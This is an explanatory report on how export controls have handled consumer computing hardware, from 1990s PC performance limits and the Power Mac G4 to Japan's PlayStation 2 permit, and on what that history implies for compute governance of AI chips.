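# Consumer electronics under security controls, and what they show about governing AI computing power

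## How governments control computing hardware

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Fast computers have long been controlled because a machine that models the weather can also help design a weapon. The controls usually cover specialised equipment for laboratories, companies and armies. But ordinary consumer products have become fast enough to be covered several times: personal computers in the 1990s, Sony's PlayStation 2 games console in 2000 and, since 2023, Nvidia's fastest graphics cards for home gaming PCs.

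These episodes are also relevant to AI. The chips that provide compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, share their origins with gaming hardware. Some researchers and governments want to steer AI development by limiting, tracking or attaching conditions to access to these chips, an approach called compute governance. Its prospects depend partly on what a government can do about a powerful device that anyone can buy, which is an old problem in export control.

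### Lists, licences and destinations

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, sets the export rules. BIS's *Part 730*, the general introduction to the regulations, defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. A supercomputer fits that description, and so, in principle, do many products in an electronics shop. The regulations also cover purely civilian items, but BIS says that only a relatively small percentage of the exports under its rules need a licence application.

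In ordinary cases, exporters use two documents to determine whether they need a licence. The Commerce Control List describes items by their technical parameters, and a country chart shows which destinations require a licence for each entry. If one is required, the exporter then checks whether a licence exception applies. For computers and chips, the parameter is typically a performance figure, and the level above which a licence is required is called a chip threshold. BIS defends this detail on the ground that precise, objective criteria let exporters work out their position without waiting for an official's interpretation. That is a real advantage, but a fixed threshold is not adjusted for how quickly ordinary products reach it.

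BIS also sorts countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. But restricted buyers can also get goods through friendly countries. Under its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS has required licences since 19 November 2026 for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it saw a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, meaning the movement of a controlled good to a buyer or country that may not receive it. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

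An item's destination reveals little about its buyer, so other rules cover the end user (who will have the item) and the end use (what it will be used for). The licence requirement for advanced chips applies to companies headquartered in D:5 countries and Macau, wherever they operate. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) therefore advises exporters to trace a customer's ultimate owners. The November 2026 rule adds an end-use control: an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS (2026) presented this as a way to stop customers from getting round the shipment limits by using chips remotely. For example, a customer in Shenzhen can use a chip in a Malaysian data centre without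 the chip entering China.

A licence may also carry conditions. Under a BIS rule (Federal Register, 2026), a seller of certain chips to China may ship at most half as much of the product to China and Macau as it ships to customers for use in the United States. The buyer must also screen its own remote users.

Other countries have their own systems, which they coordinate through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. The members agree on common lists, and each state implements them under its own law. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Public Docs Vol III Comp. of Best Practice Documents* (2018) gives the criteria for choosing dual-use items. An item should matter to military capabilities. Members should then weigh whether states outside the group can supply it, whether they can control its export effectively, and whether they can specify it clearly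 and objectively. Under a further note, members should leave "general commercially applied materials or components" off the stricter "Sensitive List", so the drafters evidently foresaw the problem with everyday goods.

### Foreign availability

Exporters commonly object that a control is pointless if a foreign supplier sells the same thing, because the customer gets the goods anyway and the home industry loses the sale. US regulations provide a formal procedure for this argument, called foreign availability, and BIS's *Part 768* sets out the tests. The item must be available in fact to the country concerned, come from a non-US source, be of comparable quality, and be available in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective. If the Commerce Secretary finds that all four conditions hold, the national security control on the item normally ends. The President can keep the control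 anyway, but must then actively negotiate with the governments of the supplying countries to end the alternative supply.

The procedure still reflects the Cold War (as of June 2026, its list of "controlled countries" includes Estonia and Latvia), and the quantity test is its most dated part. For a controlled country, BIS defines a sufficient quantity as one that meets the country's military needs. A weapons laboratory might need only a few fast computers, while a company training a leading AI model needs tens of thousands of chips. If a few hundred machines get past the controls, the control on the laboratory has failed, but the AI company has gained little. The same evidence of smuggling or foreign supply can therefore count heavily against one control and only lightly against another, depending on what the government wanted to prevent.

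Foreign availability also differs from controllability, which is whether a government can in practice keep a good from a buyer. A gaming graphics card may have no foreign rival of comparable quality and still reach a banned buyer through resellers.

### The case for compute as a point of control

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the founding case for compute governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that AI development depends on data, algorithms, compute and skilled people, and that data and algorithms are very hard to control. Others can easily copy a published algorithm, and nobody can recall it. A chip, however, is a physical object, and nobody else can use it while one person is using its full capacity.

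They derive four properties of compute from this. It is detectable, because training frontier models takes tens of thousands of chips in very large buildings. They calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which are Nvidia server processors, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and read their specifications. Finally, few firms make it. When the paper appeared, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could supply.

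The growth of AI strengthened the case for controlling hardware, because a project that needs more chips is harder to hide. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI models had doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, while the computing power that a given sum buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more and linking more chips together.

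All of this concerns data-centre chips, which is what the paper means by "AI chips". It recommends that governments leave small-scale computing alone, but warns that as consumer chips become more powerful, buyers could use them for the purposes that export controls aim to prevent. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is sceptical even about controls on specialised hardware. Export controls depend on someone being able to check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, spot diversion through third countries, and stop buyers from combining many weaker chips or renting the equivalent in the cloud. Ansari argues that the controls themselves currently provide none of these abilities.

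### What changes when the product is on a shop shelf

According to Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, international cooperation on export controls assumes that governments can know whom to target, control the transfer of the technology, and define the controlled items. Consumer electronics challenge all three assumptions.

The Wassenaar Arrangement gives companies a list of questions for spotting suspicious buyers, such as whether the customer is new, seems unfamiliar with the product, or wants something too capable for the stated purpose. A firm that sells a few machine tools a year can answer these. They are less useful in a computer shop, where nearly every customer is new, many know little about graphics cards, and plenty buy more performance than they need.

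Transfers are even harder to control. For the most sensitive items, the same guidelines describe case-by-case licences, statements from the end user, promises not to re-export and, where necessary, checks after delivery. Officials might manage this for a hundred large computers, but they cannot do it for a product that sells in the millions, fits in a backpack and is resold a year later. In the US, BIS's rules apply to re-exports as well as to the original sale, but officials can't enforce them until they learn of the resale.

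A gaming card's speed can be measured like any other chip's, but defining the item to be controlled is still hard because regulators need a number that separates AI developers from people who play games. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists defining chip and cluster specifications for model training as one of the field's unsolved problems. It also cautions that tools for monitoring advanced hardware could be used to spy on individuals who use it legitimately, a risk that grows if the hardware is in people's homes.

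A consumer chip keeps two of the four properties cited in the case for governing compute. It can still be measured, and it still comes from a small number of designers and factories. It largely loses the other two, detectability and excludability, once it is sold. Governments therefore have far more leverage over the manufacturers of consumer hardware than over its eventual owners.

### Chip speed, cluster capacity and training total

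A rule can limit the speed of a single chip, the capacity of a cluster (many chips or computers linked to work on one task) or the total arithmetic in a training run. The units are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a basic step of arithmetic. FLOP measures a total amount of work, like kilometres driven, while FLOP/s (operations per second) measures speed, like kilometres per hour.

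Current US chip thresholds use total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. For clusters, a US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report any with a capacity above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, if it sat in one data centre and had fast enough internal links. That order also set a training-compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for a model. President Trump's administration revoked it in January 2025, but its numbers show neatly how the quantities fit together:

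total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice; they lose the rest to waiting for data and other delays. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, roughly the speed of an H100, and runs them at 40% utilisation for 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days:

100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 2,500,000 = 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

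The chips have a combined peak of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, the order's limit for a cluster. A cluster at that limit could reach the order's limit for a model in about a month.

The November 2026 rule sets a much lower limit. According to Morrison Foerster, it is 12,000,000 TPP in total, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit, and it applies to compute for companies from D:5 countries or Macau. If the chip in the example reaches its speed with 16-bit numbers, it has a TPP of 16,000, so the limit equals 750 chips. At 40% utilisation, they would take a little over a year to perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

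A home graphics card a fifth as fast as the data-centre chips would take about 40,000 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at the same utilisation. Half a million of them would take the same 29 days as before. Each card might fall below a chip threshold, which would then not stop the project. A limit on clusters would apply if the cards were in one building, but perhaps not if they were scattered across thousands of homes. A limit on total training compute covers the work wherever it happens, but enforcing it requires knowing about the work, and Ansari notes that governments with such thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves.

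The arithmetic also overstates what the home cards can do. It assumes 40% utilisation, but the interconnect, the links that carry data between chips, is far slower between houses than inside a data centre. How much this reduces performance is an engineering question, and the answer has changed over time. That answer directly affects which of these limits still works when shops sell the hardware, a question that the history of consumer devices can help to settle.

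## Personal computers under supercomputer limits, 1993 to 2006

In the summer of 1993, the fastest computer that an American company could export without a licence was roughly a PC with a 33-megahertz Intel 486 processor. Hobbyists could buy one for about $1,000, according to HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993). Computer makers warned the White House that tens of thousands of faster models would go on sale before the end of the year and overwhelm the Commerce Department with licence applications.

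The US government had already loosened its export controls on PCs once, in January 1985. Until the mid-1980s it controlled nearly all computer exports to communist countries, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense departments. The 1985 change freed the first generation of PCs, including IBM's PC-XT. Factories around the world were making millions of them, and officials had no practical way to track where they went.

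### MTOPS and the four tiers

Regulators rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. CoCom, the Western allies' Cold War export control group, had adopted the measure in 1990. Engineers calculated a machine's rating by taking the speed of each processing unit from its specifications, adjusting it for word length (the number of bits the unit handled at once) and combining the units by a formula. Unlike FLOP/s, MTOPS also counted operations on whole numbers. The rating was a theoretical peak that ignored software, so two computers with the same rating could perform very differently on a real problem.

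Before September 1993, a computer generally needed an export licence above 12.5 MTOPS and counted as a supercomputer above 195. A supercomputer's foreign buyer might have to accept round-the-clock surveillance or audits of what the machine was doing. The Clinton administration then removed the licence requirement for most exports up to 194 MTOPS and proposed raising the supercomputer threshold to 2,000, but had to settle for 1,500. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, attributes the lower figure to objections from Japan, the other main supplier. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) attributes it to lobbying by the US government's arms control agency.

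In January 1996 the administration replaced this scheme with four tiers of countries. Close allies in Tier 1 could buy any computer without a licence. Tier 2 covered countries of minimal concern, including much of Latin America, Africa and Asia. Tier 3 covered countries that the administration considered a security or proliferation risk, among them Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel. In Tier 3 the limit was lower for military buyers than for civilian ones. Tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, faced a near-embargo.

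| Announced | In force | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| – | Before September 1993 | 12.5 generally; 195 for the supercomputer category |
| September 1993 | Late 1993 to February 1994 | 194 for most countries; 1,500 for the supercomputer category |
| October 1995 | January 1996 | Tier 2: 10,000. Tier 3: 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military |
| 1 July 1999 | 3 August 1999 (military limit: 23 January 2000) | Tier 2: 20,000. Tier 3: 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military |
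| 1 February 2000 | March 2000 (military limit: 14 August 2000) | Tier 2: 33,000. Tier 3: 20,000 civilian, 12,500 military |
| 3 August 2000 | 13 October 2000 | Tier 2: 45,000. Tier 3: 28,000 for all buyers |
| 10 January 2001 | 19 January 2001 | Tier 2 merged into Tier 1. Tier 3: 85,000 |
| 2 January 2002 | 5 March 2002 | Tier 3: 190,000 |
| December 2005 | 24 April 2006 | Adjusted peak performance of 0.75 weighted teraflops replaces MTOPS |

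Popular accounts often get these numbers wrong, so the official texts are safer to use. For 1999 to 2001, these are four documents from the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS): *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (March 2000), a rule with the same title (October 2000), and *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001). The 2002 figure comes from McLoughlin and Fergusson, who elsewhere give the Tier 2 limit of early 2000 as both 30,000 and 33,000; the rule has 33,000.

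Between January 1996 and March 2002, the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 rose 27-fold, equivalent to doubling about every 15 months. However, it stayed the same for three and a half years, then rose five times in 31 months. Apple designed a new desktop computer towards the end of those three and a half years.

### The Power Mac G4

Apple launched the Power Mac G4 on 31 August 1999. TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* gives the 450-megahertz model a rating of 2,775 MTOPS. If the rating scales with clock speed, the slowest model, at 400 megahertz, reached about 2,470. Both figures are above 2,000 MTOPS, which was still the licence limit for military buyers in Tier 3 and was also the level at which a separate law began to apply to civilian ones.

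That law was the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, which Congress passed in November 1997. It required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Officials had ten days to respond, and if the Commerce, Defense, State or Energy Department objected, the exporter had to apply for a licence. The President could raise the threshold, but only 180 days after sending Congress a report justifying the change.

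The export rules for the G4 depended on the customer. Buyers in Tier 1 or Tier 2 needed no licence. A civilian buyer in Tier 3 could receive the machine after the ten-day notice, because the civilian licence limit had just risen to 12,300 MTOPS, but a military buyer there needed a licence. Tier 4 was closed in practice, to slower PCs as well as the G4. Even in 2006, the anti-terrorism controls on computers started at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386.

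These conditions lasted a little under five months. On 23 January 2000, both the notification level and the military limit rose to 6,500 MTOPS, well above the G4's performance. Apple could have known the date before the launch, because President Clinton had announced the change on 1 July and reported to Congress on 26 July, and the bureau had published the rule on 3 August.

Apple used the export ban in its marketing while it lasted. Asiaweek's *iMac, G3, But No G4?* (1999) quotes an Apple marketing director as saying of the ban, "Boy, have we had fun with it." In a television advertisement, tanks surrounded a G4 while a narrator called it the first personal computer to be "classified as a weapon by the US government" and said that Pentium PCs were harmless. According to the newsletter Pessimists Archive, Steve Jobs told audiences that the export ban covered more than 50 countries.

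The law mostly did not ban the G4, because a civilian in Moscow or Beijing could buy one after the notice period, but the rules were impractical for a desktop computer sold through dealers. For every sale, the exporter had to file a form with nearly all the information that a licence application required, including the user's identity, and then report on the shipment. The Commerce Department also had to check the machine after delivery. An Associated Press report quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000) described the situation more accurately than the advertisement did, stating that until January, Apple was unable to *market* the G4 in more than 50 countries.

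Even so, the limits do not explain every case in which a computer was unavailable. Asiaweek blamed the US government for the G4's absence from Apple's launch event in Hong Kong, but the bureau's 1999 rule lists Hong Kong in Tier 2, where the limit was 20,000 MTOPS. Apple may have feared that dealers would resell the machines in mainland China, or it may have been short of stock.

The claim about weapons is wrong because the G4 fell under the Commerce Department's rules for dual-use goods, while the State Department licenses munitions under a separate system. The G4 was also not the first PC subject to export controls, which had earlier applied to the PC-XT and the 486. *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4*, a 2026 Tom's Hardware article, still repeated the story that the Pentagon had banned the computer in 50 countries.

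### Finding the lowest controllable computer

The 2,000 MTOPS limit had looked too low from the start. The administration relied heavily on Goodman and colleagues' study when it set the limit for military buyers in 1996, but the study had concluded that governments could not effectively control computers below 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. The General Accounting Office, which investigates the executive branch for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (1998) that officials could neither explain nor document why they chose 2,000. Congress also wrote that number into the defence act, along with the six-month delay for changing it.

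Goodman and colleagues started from three conditions that must hold for a computer control to make sense. First, some problems of great importance to national security must require a fast computer to solve properly. Second, a country of concern must have the scientific and military means to work on those problems. Third, the computers must have features that make control possible. A threshold must therefore be low enough that important applications need machines above it, and high enough that governments can control those machines.

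To find the upper bound, the researchers asked people who did military computing to name the smallest machine that was useful for their work, and then looked up its rating. To be useful, a machine often had to produce results in time. A codebreaker who needs the key within a day gets little help from a computer that takes a week. One group of research and development applications began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another group, for military operations such as detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, at about 10,000.

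The lower bound was the speed of the best machine that a country of concern could build for itself or the best Western machine that had become uncontrollable, whichever was faster. By 1995 the Western machine was usually faster, even compared with designs from Russia, China and India. Controllability can't be measured directly, so Goodman and colleagues judged it from the machine's size and age, the price of the entry-level version, the number of units in the field, the sales channel and the ease of upgrading. By nearly all of these criteria, a traditional supercomputer was easy to control. Its maker sold it directly, sent engineers to install it and knew every customer. A workstation was harder to control because it was sold through dealers, fitted in an ordinary room and ran for years without a visit from the vendor.

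The hardest cases lay in between. In mid-1995 the researchers classed two multiprocessor systems, the Cray CS6400 and Silicon Graphics' Challenge series, as the most powerful uncontrollable computers. The makers were confident that they could locate nearly all the cabinets, but they could not be sure what was inside, because a customer could buy a small version below the limit and add processors later. The study based its figure of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS on this reasoning.

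It then added a time lag, because a new model remained controllable for about two years, until many customers owned one and a second-hand market had formed. Machines that would be uncontrollable in 1997 were therefore already on sale in 1995, so the researchers could forecast the lower bound from product catalogues. They expected the bound to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

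The bound kept rising because makers of large computers had started building them from the chips used in small ones. Only PC and workstation sales were large enough to pay for developing a leading processor. Clock speeds had risen from about 20 megahertz in 1989 to between 200 and 300 megahertz, and manufacturers were putting up to 64 processors in one cabinet. Buyers could also cluster separate machines, an option the study covered only briefly. Each improvement in the chips sold to ordinary customers raised the performance that a weapons designer could get without a licence.

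The upper bound did not rise with the lower one. The computing needed for a given problem tends to fall as programmers find better methods, so the rising lower bound overtakes one application after another. New, more demanding applications may appear, but if they don't, no threshold can be both useful and enforceable. The limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilians in Tier 3 just fitted into the gap between the bounds in 1995. The study forecast that the gap below the first group of applications would close within about two years. The researchers' 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, found that controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past".

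GAO was not persuaded that the lower bound was based on evidence. The study put the point at which tracking becomes difficult anywhere from 200 to several thousand units, and it did not estimate the cost of enforcement. GAO also found that Tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. That finding does not refute Goodman and colleagues, whose argument was mainly about American machines leaking through dealers and resale. But agencies gave GAO no evidence that countries of concern had upgraded American machines in violation of the rules, so the study's claim of an unstoppable leak was partly an inference from how the market worked.

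### The fight over raising the limits

The computer industry complained that the limits lagged behind the market. Both sides argued their case at a May 2000 hearing, transcribed in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers* (2000). Dan Hoydysh, speaking for a coalition of computer exporters, said that its members wanted to sell business servers with two, four or eight processors, while real supercomputers had thousands. France's atomic energy agency had just ordered a supercomputer of roughly five million MTOPS, 250 times the limit then in force for civilian buyers in Tier 3. He argued that exports paid for the research that kept American technology ahead, and that policing ordinary servers took up time officials could have spent on dangerous goods.

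Hoydysh asked Congress to cut its six-month review to 30 days. The G4 shows why companies cared about the delay. According to Johnston, a Sun Microsystems executive had told Congress in 1994 that the company's products had an average life of 18 months, so a review could take up a third of a product's time on the market. Senator Fred Thompson, the committee's chairman, replied in effect that Congress was deciding whether whole classes of computers should need licences, not holding up individual sales, and that every recent change had gone the exporters' way.

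Critics' more basic objection to the increases was that nobody had worked out the harm. The Defense Department made no threat assessment before the 1996 reform because nobody had asked it for one. GAO's Harold Johnson testified that the government had since raised the limits based on expected sales. The Tier 3 levels announced in July 1999 roughly matched computers with four and eight Intel processors due a year later. Johnson did not assume that the limits should be lower, and said a proper analysis might show that the serious risks began at levels even higher than those under control.

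In a partial assessment in June 1998, the Energy Department concluded that fast computers would help China's nuclear programme the most, especially under a ban on test explosions. A newcomer building a simple bomb could manage with PCs. India and Pakistan, which had just tested weapons, might now make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. The G4 fell within that range, so the government could not justify releasing it on the grounds that it was harmless, only on the grounds that there was no workable way to keep it from those two countries.

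Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group on nuclear proliferation, thought this principle was dangerous. At the hearing he examined a proposed law that would lift controls on any item with "mass-market status" and found that it would also lift them on the precision switches that trigger nuclear weapons. He suggested giving exporters a warning list of suspect buyers, beginning with 50 Chinese organisations, and said Hoydysh had agreed that industry would welcome more such guidance.

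The known diversions are better evidence for Milhollin's suggestion than for low limits. After the 1996 reform, sellers had to judge for themselves whether a Tier 3 customer was civilian or military. Export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister announced that his ministry had acquired Silicon Graphics computers, rated at about 4,500 MTOPS, for the nuclear weapons laboratory Chelyabinsk-70. The company said it had believed they were for environmental science, though the laboratory appeared in a Commerce Department directory of Russian defence sites. An IBM subsidiary was later fined $8.5 million for illegally sending 17 computers to another Russian weapons laboratory. The sellers had failed to identify the buyer, and the rules already required a licence for such customers, so a lower threshold would have added nothing.

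The dispute did not follow party lines. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers* reports that Republicans in Congress wrote to Clinton to demand higher limits. Representative Christopher Cox also supported a revision, though he had just led an inquiry into China's acquisition of American technology. Indexing the limits would have made them rise automatically with the market. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and recommended indexing, but the Defense Department refused it in 1999. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 to keep the computer provisions of the defence act.

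### A formula that let the PC go

By 2004, a typical new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. The fastest would have exceeded the 1996 limit for Tier 2 but were far below the limit of 190,000 MTOPS then in force. MTOPS remained a flawed measure, however. PC processors had acquired special instructions for sound and video that performed many operations on short numbers. MTOPS counted these operations and so overstated the scientific power of such machines by as much as a factor of two, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

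The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, the precision that serious simulation needs. It also weights them by the type of processor:

adjusted peak performance = Σ (weight × peak 64-bit operations per second)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Vector processors apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and they powered many specialised supercomputers. Under the new limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops, a vector machine needed a licence above 0.83 trillion operations per second, while a machine with ordinary processors could reach 2.5 trillion. The Wassenaar countries had agreed on this formula in December 2005. BIS also deleted a section of its regulations on high-performance computers that had prompted many questions from PC owners.

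The new formula, adjusted peak performance, worked because it left out operations on short numbers, which consumer chips did best. That was reasonable while regulators were worried about nuclear simulation. But AI chips do most of their work on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and the current US chip measure, TPP, counts short-number operations again.

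## Game hardware under export rules: the PlayStation 2 and video game controllers

In early 2000, while the United States was raising its limits on PCs, Japan put a games console under export control. Sony launched the PlayStation 2 in Japan on 4 March and shipped 1.4 million within a month. On 16 April, Japanese newspapers reported that people would need a government permit to take more than one out of the country. Widescreen Review's *Japan Slaps Export Controls On PlayStation2* (2000) cites the Kyodo news agency as saying that the console was the first to come under the country's export control law.

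### The Japanese permit

Under that law, the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Law, the trade ministry had designated the console and its eight-megabyte memory card as "general-purpose products related to conventional weapons". "General-purpose" means dual-use, and "conventional weapons" separates these goods from those related to missiles and to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. METI's *Security Export Control Guidance [Introduction]* (2025), a handbook from the present trade ministry, still divides the international control groups this way and places the Wassenaar Arrangement under conventional weapons. Out-Law, a law firm's news service, reported that Japan had classified the console as a military weapon, the same mistake Apple encouraged people to make about the G4.

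Japan's control list applies to exports to every country, so Sony needed permission even for the United States and Europe. The law required approval only for restricted goods worth more than 50,000 yen, then about $479. A PlayStation 2 cost 39,800 yen, so a traveller could carry one console abroad without a permit, but not two, which were worth 79,600 yen. A Reuters report, *Sony* (Chang, 2000), puts the threshold at "more than two" consoles, which doesn't fit the prices it gives. The maximum penalty was five years in prison or a fine of $18,900, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*.

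The control caused Sony little trouble. The company told Reuters that it had known about the restrictions since the launch, already had permission to export to the United States and Europe, and faced only some additional paperwork. A spokesman had told the Los Angeles Times only that Sony expected to receive a permit, so it is uncertain when Sony got permission. Sony still planned to ship three million consoles to each market in 2000 and 2001. Industry sources worried that the control would put Sony at a disadvantage against Microsoft, whose Xbox was due in late 2001. But a Sony official said the console had to stay competitive for five years, and that the company could not weaken it just to avoid a government control.

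By 18 April the ministry had simplified the procedure. Widescreen Review's *Japan Eases Export Limits On Sony PlayStation2* (2000) quoted the trade minister, Takashi Fukaya, as saying, "It is, after all, a general-purpose product." Hong's *Loosened Controls* (2000) reported that the ministry had reclassified the console as a general-purpose product, but the designation had included that phrase from the start. Neither article describes the new procedure, so it is unclear whether a tourist with two consoles, who had no staff to handle the forms as Sony did, still needed a permit.

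### Encryption or missile guidance

Press accounts gave two different reasons for the control. A short notice in Game Developer, a trade publication, attributed it to the system's encryption technology. Hong also attributed a first control in March to encryption, but added that the ministry imposed further restrictions in April because the components could be adapted for weapons. Reuters described a single control, dating from March, and cited missile guidance as the reason.

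The missile explanation was based on the console's ability to process detailed images quickly. Military analysts gave the example of a Tomahawk cruise missile, which has to process images of its route fast enough to stay on course. The government also had recent reasons to worry about civilian goods. In December 1998 the South Korean military had sunk a North Korean submarine that turned out to contain Japanese civilian radar and communications equipment, and in January 2000 Japanese police arrested two men on suspicion of illegally shipping parts for anti-tank rocket launchers to Iran.

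Legends Revealed's *Did Iraq Really Use Playstation 2 to Help Develop Their Weapon Systems?* (2012) reports that Japan required approval for encryption above 56 bits, and that the PlayStation 2's memory card used 128-bit encryption, which Sony said it needed to stop people copying videos and music. The number of bits is the length of the secret key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, so a 128-bit key has 2<sup>72</sup> times as many possible values as a 56-bit one. The 128-bit figure needs some caution, because Sony's processor was also a "128-bit" design and a journalist could easily have confused the two.

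Encryption is the better explanation for at least part of the control, because the ministry also listed the memory card, which can store encrypted data but cannot process images for a missile. The missile explanation came mainly from newspapers and unnamed industry sources, while the ministry official who spoke to Reuters confirmed only the control and its date. The ministry may well have had both encryption and image processing in mind. The April restrictions that Hong describes as a second round were probably the first round, which newspapers reported that month.

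The value limit also doesn't fit well with the fear that consoles would be used to guide missiles, because a missile needs only one guidance computer and anyone could take one console out of Japan.

### Freeing encryption by how it is sold

Governments were already lifting export controls on encryption in consumer products. In December 1998 the Wassenaar members agreed to stop controlling ordinary encryption with keys of up to 56 bits, and mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. In December 2000 they dropped the 64-bit limit for mass-market products. If the PlayStation 2 did use 128-bit encryption, it exceeded that limit at launch but could have qualified for the exemption under the terms agreed nine months later.

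To qualify, a product has to be on general sale from stock at retail, in a shop, by mail order, by telephone or online. The user must not be able to change its encryption easily, and must be able to install it without substantial help from the supplier. The supplier has to give the authorities technical details if they ask. Since the change in 2000, the strength of the encryption has not affected whether a product qualifies.

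These conditions resemble those Goodman and colleagues used to judge whether a computer was controllable. But the computer rules turned that judgement into a number, which officials had to keep raising. The encryption exemption applies the conditions directly, so officials don't need to revise it when products get stronger.

The EU implements the Wassenaar controls through the European Commission's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025). Japan also has an exclusion for commercially sold encryption. In a 2021 letter from CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export control information, industry specialists asked the ministry to revise its guidance on which devices could use the exclusion before going on sale. Their proposed additions included household appliances.

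A test based on sales also lets hostile buyers have the product. Gary Milhollin made that objection to the American proposal to lift controls on all mass-market goods, and it is true for encryption, because a foreign army can buy the same software as everyone else. But extra copies of an encryption program don't protect a message any better, whereas a thousand processors can do up to a thousand times as much work as one. The same exemption for chips would let a buyer assemble from shop purchases what a manufacturer could not legally sell in one order.

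### The consoles that were supposedly going to Iraq

Fears about bulk buying of the PlayStation 2 became news in December 2000. On 19 December, the website WorldNetDaily published *Why Iraq's buying up Sony PlayStation 2's* (Farah, 2000). According to Farah, a secret US Defense Intelligence Agency report stated that buyers had shipped as many as 4,000 of the consoles from the United States to Iraq in two or three months. Unnamed intelligence sources told Farah that 12 to 15 linked consoles could control a pilotless aircraft, and that Iraq could also link consoles to calculate missile paths or the yield of nuclear weapons. They also said that UN sanctions covered computers but not games consoles, and that inspectors in Jordan and Turkey rarely checked shipments under 100 pounds. Each console weighed just over four pounds, so 4,000 would have required more than 160 such shipments.

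Three days later NBC News reported a weaker version of the story, which Dunne (2000) summarised in *NBC News Says Iraqis Buying Up Playstations*. An informant had told US Customs that a group with ties to Iraq was buying thousands of PlayStations from toy shops in Detroit. Investigators learned that the group could not find any PlayStation 2s, which were scarce that Christmas. It had bought 1,400 of the original PlayStation, released in 1994. The investigators could not confirm that any had reached Iraq.

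Sony called the story unsubstantiated. Its spokeswoman said stocks were so low that anyone claiming to have a large number of the consoles was probably joking (Krebs, *Saddam Couldn't Get Playstations If He Tried*, 2000). The Register's *Iraq buys 4000 PlayStation 2s in world conquest bid* (2000) compared the report with an early-1980s scare that the Soviet military was collecting Sinclair ZX81 home computers for their processors.

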